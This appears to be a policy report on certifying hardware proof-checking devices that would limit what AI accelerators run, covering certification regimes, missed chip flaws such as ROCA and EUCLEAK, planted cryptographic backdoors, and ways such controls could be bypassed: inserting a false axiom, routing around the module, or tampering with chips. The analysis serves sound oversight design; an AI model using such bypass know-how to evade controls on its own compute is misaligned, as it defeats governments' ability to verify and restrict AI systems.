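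Each government can justify its position. Chinese and Russian officials want to look inside foreign equipment because its makers answer to governments with large intelligence services. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the NSA had intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and tampered with it. American, European and Japanese officials have seen security tests favour local companies and expose the designs of foreign ones, including their own. The same test can both improve security and give domestic companies an advantage, so an outsider usually cannot tell from the rule alone which of these a government intended.

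The problem would be harder with proof-checking devices. The CAC accused Nvidia of hiding a way to disable a chip, whereas a proof-checking device would have that function openly. Chinese officials would therefore need to know exactly who could make it refuse to run a program. They could not learn this from a denial like Nvidia's, and American officials could not learn it from a Chinese certificate.

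## What happens when a recognised certificate is wrong?

Two flaws in Infineon's security chips tested certifiers' judgement in a way that the dispute over Nvidia's H20 could not, because nobody had certified the H20. Researchers published the flaws in 2017 and 2024, after the chips had passed some of the most demanding evaluations that states recognise. Both flaws were in the cryptographic software library that Infineon supplies, so they spread to products from many other companies.

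### ROCA: keys that outsiders could calculate

In RSA, a widely used encryption method, the owner of a pair of keys publishes one and keeps the other secret. The method is safe only if nobody can calculate the secret key from the public one. Infineon's library built its keys from prime numbers with a hidden regular structure. In October 2017 a research group at Masaryk University in Brno, Czech Republic, working with Italian colleagues and the company Enigma Bridge, showed that this structure let an attacker with a lot of computing power calculate many of the secret keys without touching the card. The researchers called the flaw ROCA.

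According to CRoCS's own page, *ROCA*, certified devices had contained the flaw since at least 2012. Some had Common Criteria certificates at EAL 5 with additions, and some had FIPS 140-2 certificates. Two separate programmes had therefore missed it for about five years.

Neither Infineon nor the certifiers appear to have published a full explanation of why the evaluations missed the flaw. A key with the hidden structure still encrypts and signs correctly, so functional tests would not reveal a problem. Chip evaluators also concentrate on attempts to extract a key from the chip, but here the chip generated weak keys. At EAL 5 the evaluators could read the source code, but to find the flaw they would have had to ask whether an unusual way of choosing primes was mathematically safe. BSI leaves the strength of algorithms out of its ratings, so perhaps neither the evaluators nor the cryptographers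 examined this question.

The ROCA flaw spread because card makers build on certified chips. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found another 119 that refer to those 16. Some of the 119 certified products may be safe, since a card can use a chip without using its RSA functions. A search for the flawed RSA library's version number on the official Common Criteria website found only 32 certificates.

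### Why the warning did not reach Estonia

Estonians use their identity cards to sign documents and vote online. The flaw affected about 800,000 cards, held by more than half the population, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017), a statement by the country's information system authority (RIA). In early November 2017 the government suspended the electronic credentials on 760,000 of the cards. A month later, holders had updated about 330,000 cards with software that avoided the flawed function.

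Estonia could have acted earlier, because on 20 June an affected Austrian organisation had reported the problem to all EU members through a channel for electronic-identity incidents. Its memo named two card products and a company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. According to a reconstruction by Janovsky and colleagues, an official who started from the memo and followed references between certificates would have found over a hundred related products, but not the Estonian card, which had a French certificate and used a different Infineon chip. The only useful link was the shared library, and finding it required an expert who understood the weakness.

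The card's manufacturer, Gemalto, also claimed it had warned Estonia in June. Estonian agencies replied that the information was very vague and that they had learned of the flaw from the Czech researchers in late August, according to Postimees' *vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*.

Other countries had the same problem. Lupa.cz's *Zranitelnost ROCA* (2017) covers Slovakia's identity cards as well as Estonia's. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) describes the Estonian cards as a negligible share of the flaw's global impact. ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president* reports a former Estonian president's complaint that other governments were keeping quiet about the flaw. Estonia may have been more open than its neighbours, so the public record probably understates how many governments had to act.

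### EUCLEAK: fourteen years and about eighty evaluations

The second flaw affected digital signatures. Thomas Roche of the French security company NinjaLab found that one step of Infineon's signature calculation took slightly different amounts of time depending on secret numbers, and that the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed these differences. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, showed that an attacker could use this to copy the key from a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts. The attack requires expensive equipment, considerable skill and a few minutes with the opened device. Roche suspects that every Infineon security chip running the company's own library has the flaw. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this to him.

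Roche estimates that the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at AVA_VAN.4 or 5. These were not 80 independent attempts to find it, because all but two of the certificates he lists came from BSI, and evaluators can reuse earlier results when a maker updates a chip, as TÜV did in 2025. BSI issued many of these certificates after the discovery of ROCA, a serious flaw that evaluators had missed in the same company's library.

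The evaluators had a big advantage over Roche because they could read the source code, while he had to work out the method from the chip's emissions. He spent about two years on this, with long breaks. The evaluators' main handicap was probably that there was no known attack on this type of calculation. Roche knew of none, and he cites a 2020 paper that considered the method safe for that reason. Infineon had also protected the step by mixing in a random number, which turned out to be too short. An evaluator with a list of known attacks and about three months for the chip could easily have accepted that protection.

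Roche reported the flaw to Infineon, Yubico (which makes the YubiKey), ANSSI and BSI on 19 April 2024, and published his findings in September. Infineon had a working fix by July. BSI then issued three new certificates for computer security chips with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, and shared information with other authorities under SOG-IS's disclosure process. Heise online's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that BSI also concluded that German passports and identity cards were safe, because none combines an Infineon chip with Infineon's library.

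Corrected software helps only products that can receive it. YubiKeys made before May 2024 cannot be updated, so they will always have the flaw. German doctors and pharmacists needed new professional cards if theirs were affected. Gematik, which runs Germany's digital health network, withdrew its approval of the affected cards in January 2025. One supplier, SHC+Care, sued and won in two courts, partly because the judges saw no acute danger. Even so, heise online's *Digital Health* reports that all affected cards had to be replaced by the end of June 2026. Replacing the hardware took nearly two years even in a single country, although a certification body can reissue a certificate within months.

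According to sec-certs, one of the chip families on Roche's list now has a 2026 EU certificate at EAL 5 with AVA_VAN.5. The evaluators presumably checked the corrected calculation. The usual CCRA limit still applies to this certificate, so the flaw did not change what other governments had formally agreed to accept.

### Do higher levels mean fewer flaws?

ROCA and EUCLEAK are only two cases, and researchers chose to study Infineon's chips because they are so widely used. For a 2023 study, Janovsky and colleagues collected the public documents for 1,631 active and 3,725 archived Common Criteria certificates. Their software compared product names and versions with the US National Vulnerability Database, a public list of known security flaws. They checked the matches for a sample of 100 matched certificates and found that 89 per cent were correct.

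The software linked 362 certificates, about 7 per cent, to at least one known flaw. This is a minimum, because many flaws never reach the database. Smart cards are the most obvious gap, with only two distinct flaws in the whole category, so the later analysis excludes them.

They then asked whether products with deeper evaluations had fewer or less severe flaws during the life of the certificate. The table gives rank correlations, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that a higher grade always went with fewer or milder flaws.

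| Measure of evaluation depth | Number of flaws | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Assurance Level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis level (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |

A product's grade barely predicts how many flaws it will turn out to have, but flaws in higher-graded products tend to be somewhat less severe. This supports the evaluators' claim that they prevent some of the worst mistakes, although makers choose which products to evaluate deeply, and these products may differ in other ways. The number of known flaws also depends partly on attention, because a firewall that millions of companies use attracts more researchers than an obscure one.

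About 41 per cent of the flaws were already public when the certification body signed the certificate. Some products may have included a fix, or the flaw may have been in a part that the evaluators did not examine, but buyers usually cannot tell which. Janovsky and colleagues also read 25 official updates to certificates for products with known flaws. One update corrected three flaws that were already public when the original certificate was issued three years earlier. Others dismissed a flaw as outside the scope of the evaluation and gave the reasons only in a confidential report.

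### A dozen chips under a tenth of all certificates

In a second study, *Chain of trust*, Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) mapped how certified products depend on each other. They searched the documents of 5,394 products for the identifiers of other certificates and found 2,712 references. Two researchers read 400 of these and labelled each as pointing to either a reused component or an earlier version of the same product. The team trained a classifier on half of the labels and used it to sort the rest, with an error rate of roughly 10 per cent.

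About 62 per cent of smart cards reused a certified component, compared with under 3 per cent of products unrelated to smart cards. About a dozen chips support more than 10 per cent of all certified products, and the ten most widely used supported 23 per cent of smart cards with valid certificates in November 2023. The most widely reused chip, on which 77 products depended, contained the ROCA library.

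The researchers estimated how far a flaw would spread by taking the most widely used chip in each of 15 groups of connected products. They excluded the largest group, with 707 products, because it was too big to check by hand. On average, a critical flaw in the chip would put about 70 per cent of its group at risk. The estimate depends on whether each product uses the flawed function, which the documents often leave unclear.

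Reusing a certified component saves evaluators work, but the combined product can fail even if both parts work as described. In 2019 researchers broke a smart card that had a French certificate and used a separately certified library from the chip maker Atmel. The library offered functions protected against attacks like Roche's and a faster set without that protection, and its public documents explained the difference. The card's developers had probably chosen the fast set by mistake.

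### Do makers look for lenient certifiers?

Makers pay the laboratories that judge their products, which Janovsky and colleagues call a conflict of interest. They can also apply in any country with a certification body, as Datang did in Norway.

National bodies also differ in strictness in at least one measurable respect. When a card contains a certified chip, the German and Dutch programmes require the chip's evaluation to be no more than 18 months old. The 2024 study checked the age of the chip certificates cited in new card certifications. They exceeded the 18-month limit in 1 per cent of Dutch cases, 19 per cent of French, 23 per cent of German and 57 per cent of Spanish. The French figure fell to 4 per cent after 2020. Some certification bodies may have reassessed chips without publishing the result, so the real differences could be smaller.

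None of this shows that makers chose a certification body because it was lenient. Infineon took nearly all of its chips to its home country's certification body, BSI, and companies that went to Sweden seem to have wanted access to the American market. Comparing the flaws later found in similar products certified in different countries would be a better test, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since a maker that had found a lenient body would be unlikely to say so.

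Makers can get a good result more easily by asking for a narrower evaluation. Norway's certification body certified a network camera on the assumption that attackers could not connect a malicious device to its local network. A proof-checking device could get a certificate just as easily if its security target assumed that the data centre's owner was honest.

### When somebody plants the weakness

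Nothing suggests that Infineon intended either of its flaws. Two other cases involve intelligence agencies, and in both a hidden weakness remained for years in products that governments trusted.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating random numbers, which encryption systems need to create keys. NIST published it in a 2006 standard, with the NSA as its main author. The method uses two fixed values printed in the standard. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose these values could hold a secret number linking them and use it to predict the generator's future output from a small sample. They did not claim that the NSA had such a number.

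The validation programme made the problem worse. The standard allowed makers to generate their own fixed values, but according to Steve Marquess, who managed the validation of the OpenSSL library, a module could pass FIPS 140-2 only with the published ones. The tests could not detect a back door because they checked whether a module followed the standard, and the suspected weakness was in the standard itself. OpenSSL's validated module contained a bug that stopped this method from working at all, and the bug came to light only in December 2013.

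The New York Times reported in September 2013 that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. NIST advised against the method within days and removed it from the standard in 2015. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the company RSA Security $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening it.

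It is well documented that the NSA wrote the method, promoted it and could have built in a back door. Most cryptographers think by far the best explanation is that the agency kept the secret number, but this is an inference. In 2015 the agency's research director called its continued support for the method after 2007 regrettable, but he did not admit to a back door.

A back door made for one government may also end up helping another. Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with a fixed value of its own. In 2012 an intruder changed that value, which Juniper discovered only in 2015. Researchers led by Stephen Checkoway showed that the intruder could probably have decrypted traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect. Bloomberg later reported that investigators blamed hackers linked to China.

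Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF used internal CIA and German intelligence histories to reveal that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The Germans left in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed that foreign intelligence services had been behind the company and that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993. Outsiders have to infer which machines were weak and how much of each customer's traffic the agencies could read.

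According to the CIA's history, the designers wanted weaknesses that would pass customers' statistical tests and look like mistakes if anybody found them. Swiss police investigated the company in the 1990s and found no proof of manipulation. EUCLEAK shows how well such a disguise could work. A random number that is slightly too short looks like an ordinary engineering error, and evaluators missed the flaw for 14 years without anybody trying to deceive them.

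Many of Crypto AG's customers chose the company because Switzerland was neutral, though they were not relying on mutual recognition. The case therefore weakens the suggestion that rivals such as the United States and China could simply have a neutral country examine their chips. They would also need to know who owned the laboratory and what the host government would tolerate.

### How a revocation travels

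When a certifier misses a flaw, every government that recognises its certificates accepts the flaw too, as happened when BSI missed EUCLEAK. Recognition should also help to spread the correction, and to some extent it does. Roche had to contact only two certification bodies, and BSI passed information on through SOG-IS.

Under the CCRA, only the issuing body can withdraw a certificate, and its main duty is to announce the withdrawal in its product list. Under the more demanding EU scheme, a certification body can suspend a certificate while the maker deals with a flaw, and national authorities must share information about serious flaws with each other and with ENISA. The FIPS programme keeps a separate list, so withdrawing a Common Criteria certificate has no effect there, and officials in both systems have to act on a flaw like ROCA.

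A withdrawal takes longer to affect products that contain the withdrawn component. No arrangement automatically cancels a card's certificate when its chip loses one, so the body that certified the card has to decide whether to cancel it. Janovsky and colleagues followed 268 products that were archived while other valid certificates still relied on them. On average, valid certificates continued to refer to an archived product for more than a year. Certificates are often archived simply because five years have passed, so most of these references were probably harmless. But in one case a certification body archived four certificates because of a newly discovered flaw, and a passport application certified later still cited them.

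Certifiers also rarely explain why they end a certificate. The 2023 study found 43 certificates that had been valid for less than a year, and only two had a known flaw. Some of the rest may have ended for commercial reasons, but a foreign buyer cannot tell whether to replace the product. The study recommends that certification bodies publish the reason each time.

For proof-checking devices, the bigger problem is whether the person who finds a flaw will report it. University researchers found ROCA and a small security company found EUCLEAK, and both gave the makers time to respond before publishing. A government laboratory would have the same reason to hide a flaw in a proof-checking device as it has to keep its best attacks out of a shared catalogue. If a certifier misses a flaw, every member accepts the device as soon as the first certificate is issued, but they can learn of the flaw through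 the recognition arrangement only after somebody shares it.

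## Which existing certificates could an AI proof-checking device obtain, and who would accept them?

Suppose a French company builds a proof-checking device as a sealed module beside an AI accelerator, a chip that trains and runs large AI models. The module stores signing keys and blocks any program without a valid proof. No protection profile appears to exist for such a product, so the company would have to write its own security target. Laboratories could examine some of the module's parts in great depth but have no established method for others.

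| Part | Who could examine it today | Greatest depth | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Common Criteria laboratories | EAL 7, with formal proofs about the design | Whether the rule it enforces is a good one |
| Key storage | FIPS 140 and Common Criteria laboratories | FIPS level 4, AVA_VAN.5 | Attacks that only a government could afford |
| Tamper response | The same laboratories | FIPS level 4, AVA_VAN.5 | The same attacks |
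| Firmware loading | The same laboratories | Signature checks and attacks on the loader | Who should hold the signing keys |
| Link to the accelerator | Nobody, as a rule | None | Whether the accelerator can run without the module |
| Rule being enforced | Nobody | None | Whether keeping the rule makes the AI system safe |

### The enclosure and the link

Laboratories have the most experience with key storage and tamper response. A European certification body could probably place the module in the technical domain for hardware with security boxes, which would make AVA_VAN.5 possible. Few devices hold FIPS level 4, the top rating. In April 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counted four, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model.

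The company has to decide how much to put inside the enclosure. If it seals only the module, evaluators can use methods they know, but an attacker can reach the wiring to the accelerator. If it seals the accelerator in too, as Petrie and colleagues propose, the enclosure has to let out far more heat than an encryption device produces, and evaluators have little experience with such enclosures.

The link is the weakest part of the sealed-module design. A module in an ordinary expansion slot could read the accelerator's memory, but its readings pass through other components, which a skilled attacker could use to feed it false data. *Technical Options* therefore favours putting the checking processor on the path that data takes in and out of the accelerator. The processor could, for example, replace the network interface controller, which connects the accelerator to the rest of the data centre.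 An attacker who bypassed the processor would also lose the connection that large training runs need.

Recent attacks on AI servers show why evaluators would have to look beyond the module. Nvidia's confidential computing, which is meant to prove what software an accelerator is running, relies partly on the server's main processor. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between that processor and its memory using equipment costing under $1,000. The team extracted the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove what software they are running, and used them to defeat Nvidia's checks too. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against someone with physical access to the machine, which a data centre's owner always has.

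An attacker may not need to open the server. In July 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that a program on an Nvidia workstation card could corrupt another program's data by repeatedly accessing nearby memory. A single changed bit cut one AI model's accuracy from 80 per cent to under 1 per cent. Error-correcting memory, which Nvidia recommended in response, blocks this version of the attack. But a proof about a program assumes that the hardware runs the program as written, and a certificate for the module alone would not cover that.

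### What the highest levels demand in proof

The proof checker is mostly software, and the highest Common Criteria levels already require proofs about a product's design. At EAL 5 the maker must describe the design in a structured notation. At EAL 6 it must also supply a formal model of the security policy, a mathematical description of what the product must never allow. *Common Criteria standard* (2026), by CLEARSY, a company that writes such models for chip makers, explains that these models describe the product's data and behaviour and allow a proof that it follows the policy. At EAL 7 the maker adds a formal specification of the product's functions and a formal outline of its design, and proves that they agree with each other and with the model.

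Slides by the French software company Prove & Run (2019) show how these proofs fit together. The developers state a few properties of an abstract model, simple enough for a person to judge whether they are the right ones. They then prove that each more detailed description keeps the properties of the one above it, from the model through the functions and the design to the source code. EAL 7 does not require a formal proof for the source code, but some makers provide one anyway. Thales reached EAL 6 in 2022 and later obtained EAL 7 with the help of Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. The tool generated tens of thousands of small proofs about individual lines of code, according to CEA-List's *Towards the formal certification of security products*.

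Evaluators who receive such proofs have to decide when to trust them, as does the proof-checking device. According to *The use of Coq for Common Criteria Evaluations* (2020), ANSSI and the French research institute Inria wrote guidelines to make proofs easier to read and evaluate when they are written in Coq, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. Their *Requirements on the Use of Coq* (2021) covers, among other things, a separate program that rechecks finished proofs, and the use of axioms, which are statements a proof assumes.

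Evaluators would have to examine the device's list of permitted axioms, and who can change it, as carefully as the checker's code. If somebody adds a false axiom, even a correct checker may accept a proof of anything, so a hostile supplier would not need to find a bug in the checker.

No certified product appears to do quite the same job as an AI proof-checking device. The closest is probably a Java Card, a smart card that can load small programs. Before a program runs, somebody has to verify that it handles data only in permitted ways, which is a simple form of proof checking. Nguyen, an engineer at the card maker Gemalto, announced that one of its Java Card products had met all the development requirements of EAL 7 with the help of Coq. But the usual protection profile for these cards allows this verification to happen off the card, before loading. A certified card can then rely on a signature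 from whoever did the check, whereas a proof-checking device would have to do the check itself.

Another similar product is ProvenCore, a small operating system that keeps programs on the same chip apart. Its maker, ProvenRun, says it was the first operating system of its kind to reach EAL 7. A checker of a few hundred lines is much smaller than an operating system, so EAL 7 seems achievable for it too. The whole module would probably not reach that level, though. According to ProvenRun's *Security and certifications*, the company is aiming for only EAL 5 with additions and FIPS level 3 for ProvenCore running on its own hardware. A finished device's EAL can therefore understate how thoroughly its most important software has been proved.

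### The profile for dedicated security components

The only collaborative profile close to fitting the device covers dedicated security components, which protect the keys in a phone or computer. Work on it began because device makers needed more than the German-certified profile for security chips, which Infineon used for its controller. *Dedicated Security Components (DSC) Essential Security Requirements* (2016), from the CCRA's Development Board (CCDB), explains that the German profile concentrated on chip makers and lacked the global recognition of a collaborative profile. Only the United States and Sweden had joined the government working group, according to Common Criteria's *Dedicated Security Components*.

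The technical community published the profile's first version in September 2020, and NIAP endorsed it four days later. That version expired in April 2025. The current one, DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025), came out in November 2025 and adds post-quantum algorithms. After ten years of work, the profile still does not bring mutual recognition. In July 2026, Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)* listed all three versions as awaiting review. Because no certification body had certified any of them, the CCRA's commitments did not cover them. A body can certify a profile together with the first product that uses it, so the delay suggests that few makers have wanted to use this one.

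Even a certified version would help the French company very little. The profile requires only AVA_VAN.1, the lowest grade, for which evaluators search public sources for known flaws in similar products and test those that seem relevant. They may skip a flaw that would take expert skills and an electron microscope to exploit, as long as they explain why. The component has to resist only two kinds of physical attack: extreme temperatures and abnormal voltages that cause errors. European chip evaluators, by contrast, buy or rent expensive equipment because attackers use it.

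The profile also does not cover the proof checker. One of the component's seven services is called "Prove", but it lets the component report its own state in a way others can verify. Under the CCRA's rules, a certificate that claims a collaborative profile cannot include extra security functions, so the checker would fall outside the evaluation.

Firmware updates raise a similar problem. DSC-iTC recognises three roles: the owner's administrator, the manufacturer's administrator and the programs that use the component. *Technical Options* proposes that the device accept an update only when enough parties named in advance have approved it, and in a treaty those parties would include foreign governments. The French company could write this requirement into its own security target. Evaluators could then test whether the module counts the approvals correctly, but not whether one government had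 secretly obtained another's key.

### Five buyers

Suppose the French company gives up on the collaborative profile and obtains two certificates. ANSSI certifies the module under the EU scheme at EAL 5 with AVA_VAN.5 and adds the CCRA mark. The US-Canadian programme validates the module's encryption under FIPS 140-3. The table shows what governments would then have to accept under their current rules.

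| Buyer | Ordinary use | Classified use |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | The French certificate in full | Neither certificate is enough, because BSI has to approve the module |
| United States | The FIPS certificate for the encryption, and the French certificate as EAL 2 | Neither is enough, because NSA's route requires a NIAP evaluation and its own approval |
| Japan | The French certificate as EAL 2 | Neither, because article 3 of the CCRA allows a refusal |
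| China | Neither, and critical infrastructure needs a Chinese certificate for the encryption | Neither, and a foreign maker would probably be ineligible |
| India | The French certificate as EAL 2 | Neither, because article 3 of the CCRA allows a refusal |

Germany is the only buyer that would have to accept the results of the serious attempts to break the module. At EAL 2, the formal proofs and source code review do not count, so the United States, Japan and India would not have to accept most of the work on the proof checker.

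The American row has a further gap because NIAP evaluates products against approved profiles, and none exists for proof-checking devices. An American company with the same product would probably have to seek its Common Criteria certificate abroad. The NSA would also have to decide where the device fits in its approved designs, which are meant to protect classified data, not to control what an AI system may run.

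China's rules may be less strict for private buyers than the table suggests. Proof-checking devices are not on the 2023 list of products that need certification before sale, so a private Chinese company could perhaps buy the module without any certificate, unless regulators classified it as one of the listed security products. For important government and banking networks, the Chinese ownership rule would exclude the French company however well its module performed.

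The classified column probably matters most for these devices, and there none of the five has to accept a foreign certificate.

### The rule and the model behind the proof

Evaluators can test whether the module enforces a rule, but they take the rule as given. Suppose the rule limits the computation any one training run may use. *Technical Options* describes how devices could count the operations across many accelerators, and a laboratory could check the counting. The certificate would still be correct if a developer trained a dangerous model just below the limit, or split the work into several smaller runs where the rule allowed it.

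The proof also depends on a model of how the AI system's actions affect the world. For the bound that Dalrymple and colleagues give to stay at 99 per cent over a million actions, the chance that the model is wrong at any one step would have to be about one in a hundred million. To support that figure by testing alone, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, experimenters would need about 300 million independent trials without an error. The trials would also have to resemble the conditions in which the system later works, including any that an adversary creates. No security laboratory does anything like this, and AVA_VAN grades do not measure how often such a model is wrong.

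### Is the delivered chip the one the laboratory examined?

Certification answers part of this question. At the higher levels, evaluators inspect the factories and delivery procedures. But they test samples, and a buyer normally cannot confirm that a particular chip matches them. This matters far more if a government might have altered the chips during delivery.

*Technical Options* suggests publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. If 1 per cent of a data centre's modules had been altered, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. But in a data centre with 100,000 modules, 1 per cent means 1,000 accelerators outside the agreement. Detailed scans also destroy the chip, so inspectors would want to keep the sample small.

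The calculation optimistically assumes that a scan reveals every change. In 2023, researchers from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy tested this on four chips. One team secretly altered the design files, and another compared them with electron microscope images of the real chips. The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the most modern chip, which was made with a 28-nanometre process. Leading AI accelerators use much finer structures, but the module doesn't need them, so its maker could choose an older process that inspectors can examine reliably.

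The flexHEG engineers also consider designs that depend less on scanning. The module could run on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure may make alterations easier to spot, and a factory would find it harder to plant a useful trap because it would not know where each function will go. Alternatively, the module could contain three processors from different makers and act only when at least two agree. A single dishonest maker could not then get a forbidden program approved, but using more suppliers may also create more opportunities for sabotage.

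### Certification and the pace of chips

FIPS validation has recently taken 12 to 18 months on average. ANSSI notes that Common Criteria evaluations, unlike its own quick certificate, have no time limit. Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release new data-centre technology every year. If the French company had to certify a new module for every accelerator, each certificate could arrive after the next generation had gone on sale.

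*Technical Options* estimates that accelerator makers would need one to four years to build checking hardware into all the leading designs. Older accelerators would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If certification began only after the designs were finished and took 12 to 18 months, the total would rise to 4.7 to 9.4 years.

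A separate module could avoid much of this delay because evaluators could reuse its results with each new accelerator, as they do when a card maker builds on a certified chip. But under the 18-month limit that Germany and the Netherlands apply to smart card chips, the module would need a fresh assessment for at least every second yearly generation, and somebody would have to examine its link to each new accelerator.

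A certificate covers a named version, but the designers want to change the device's checks as AI develops. If every new rule required new firmware, the device would spend much of its life running uncertified software, and faster laboratories would only shorten those periods. The company could avoid this by keeping the proof checker fixed and loading the rules separately, as data that the participating governments sign. A laboratory would then certify each version of the checker only once, and governments could argue about the rules without reopening its evaluation.

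## Should proof-checking devices have one international authority, linked national ones or separate ones?

An international agreement on AI could require data centres to use proof-checking devices, and its signatories would have to decide whose approval a device needs. They could set up one international authority to certify every device, or leave certification to national bodies and accept each other's certificates, as the CCRA members do. They could also require several states to approve each device, or let each state examine devices itself and disregard all other certificates.

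These options differ mainly in how many approvals are enough, and so in how much damage a dishonest certifier can do.

| Option | Decision rule | What a dishonest certifier could do |
|---|---|---|
| One international authority | Its certificate counts everywhere | Approve a flawed device for everyone |
| National authorities that recognise each other | Any member's certificate counts everywhere | Approve a flawed device for everyone |
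| Joint approval | All the chosen states, or a set number, must approve | Block a sound device, but not get a flawed one through alone |
| Separate national regimes | Each state's approval counts only for itself | Mislead only its own government |

### What each rule does to the error rate

Suppose a device has a hidden flaw, and each of five certifiers has a 10 per cent chance of missing it, whatever the others find. If any one approval is enough and the maker may apply to all five, the device is rejected only when all five catch the flaw. This happens 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵), so the flawed device gets a certificate 41 per cent of the time. If all five must approve, the device is certified only when all five miss the flaw, which happens 0.001 per cent of the time (0.1⁵).

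Requiring all five approvals also blocks more devices that are sound. If each certifier wrongly rejects a sound device 5 per cent of the time, at least one of the five will reject it 23 per cent of the time.

Certifiers who use the same methods will often miss the same flaws. Suppose each of five certifiers misses 10 per cent of flaws, and half of these misses come from a gap in an attack catalogue they all use. Then all five miss the same 5 per cent of flaws, and only their other misses are independent.

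| Rule | Flawed device passes if misses are independent | Flawed device passes if half the misses are shared | Sound device fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certifier decides | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 41% | 28% | Almost never |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 5.0% | 23% |

Shared blind spots make the any-one rule a little safer, because a maker gains less by trying a second certifier that works like the first. But they remove nearly all the advantage of unanimity, because the chance that a flawed device passes all five certifiers rises 5,000-fold. Adding more certifiers with the same attack catalogue would never bring that chance below 5 per cent. The EUCLEAK flaw in Infineon's chips was probably missed because of a shared blind spot, since nobody seems to have known an attack that would have revealed it.

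Mutual recognition works better when certifiers use the same methods, because their results are then comparable, but for joint approval it helps if they keep some methods secret. Each state could try its secret attacks on the device in private and announce only whether it passed. But if a government refused approval without giving reasons, nobody else could tell whether it had found a flaw or wanted to obstruct the others.

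The 10 per cent figure is an illustration, and it may be too favourable to certifiers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a hardware expert who said researchers had broken every hardware security module they obtained. That is probably an exaggeration, since nobody had publicly broken the four FIPS level 4 devices on sale in 2025.

The calculation also assumes that certifiers approve flawed devices only by mistake. If one certifier approves whatever its government tells it to, the any-one rule lets the flawed device through every time. Under unanimity, the device gets through only if the other four all miss the flaw, which happens 0.01 per cent of the time if their misses are independent and about 5 per cent if half are shared.

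### One international authority

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the study by Petrie and colleagues, Aarne and Petrie expect that states would eventually need an international body for these devices. It would standardise the design, oversee production, and keep a register of chips, chip factories and data centres. It would also help states agree which chips are powerful enough to need a device. They expect the body to start with a quick interim standard based on existing technology.

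The main advantage of a single international authority is that it could follow every device from the factory to the data centre, whereas a certificate is based on checks of a design and a few samples. Under Aarne and Petrie's proposal, factory machines would make only the approved processor unless a representative of the authority allowed a change. Someone other than the manufacturer would test each chip at a randomly assigned site. Each major bloc could keep an observer in the factory.

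About one in every thousand finished devices would then go through much longer tests. If an attacker slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Customers would also receive devices chosen at random, so a saboteur could not direct a bad batch to one buyer. A national certification body could do little of this in a rival's factory.

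A single authority would also spare small states the cost of their own laboratories. But if it missed a flaw, every member would accept the flawed device, and no other certifier would have a reason to check it.

The closest model for an international authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It has its own inspectors, cameras and seals, but needs governments to let them in. In December 2002 North Korea removed the agency's seals and cameras from its nuclear site at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, choose which of their civilian facilities to open to the agency. The IAEA therefore has little experience of inspecting the most sensitive sites of the states that lead in AI.

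An international authority for proof-checking devices could become more powerful than the IAEA. The IAEA's cameras cannot shut down a reactor, but an authority that controlled the devices' updates could stop a country's AI systems. Major powers would probably refuse to give it that ability unless each of them could veto its decisions, which would amount to joint approval.

The authority would also have little to certify at first. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Those that treaty verification needs most, such as counting computation on the chip, are still in research and development.

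### National authorities that recognise each other

Mutual recognition would be much quicker to set up because the certification bodies and laboratories already exist. It would also keep the CCRA's advantages, since makers would pay for one evaluation, states would not need a treaty, and any member could stop accepting another's certificates.

This option uses the any-one rule, so the weakest certifier sets the standard for every state. If the states are rivals, that certifier may answer to the government whose data centre the device is supposed to control. A shadow certification would not reveal a plan to falsify one certificate.

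Mutual recognition therefore suits states that do not expect to deceive each other. Members of an alliance could use it to avoid repeating each other's evaluations, and then negotiate with a rival alliance as a group.

### Approval by several states

Aarne and Petrie propose that a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, control updates to the devices' software and rules. Each would hold a signing key, and a device would install an update only if all of them had signed it. Smaller states could share one key. Aarne and Petrie also consider voting by majority or supermajority, but a winning coalition could then approve an update that slows down a type of chip that one country mainly uses. They expect major states to insist on enough votes to block such a change.

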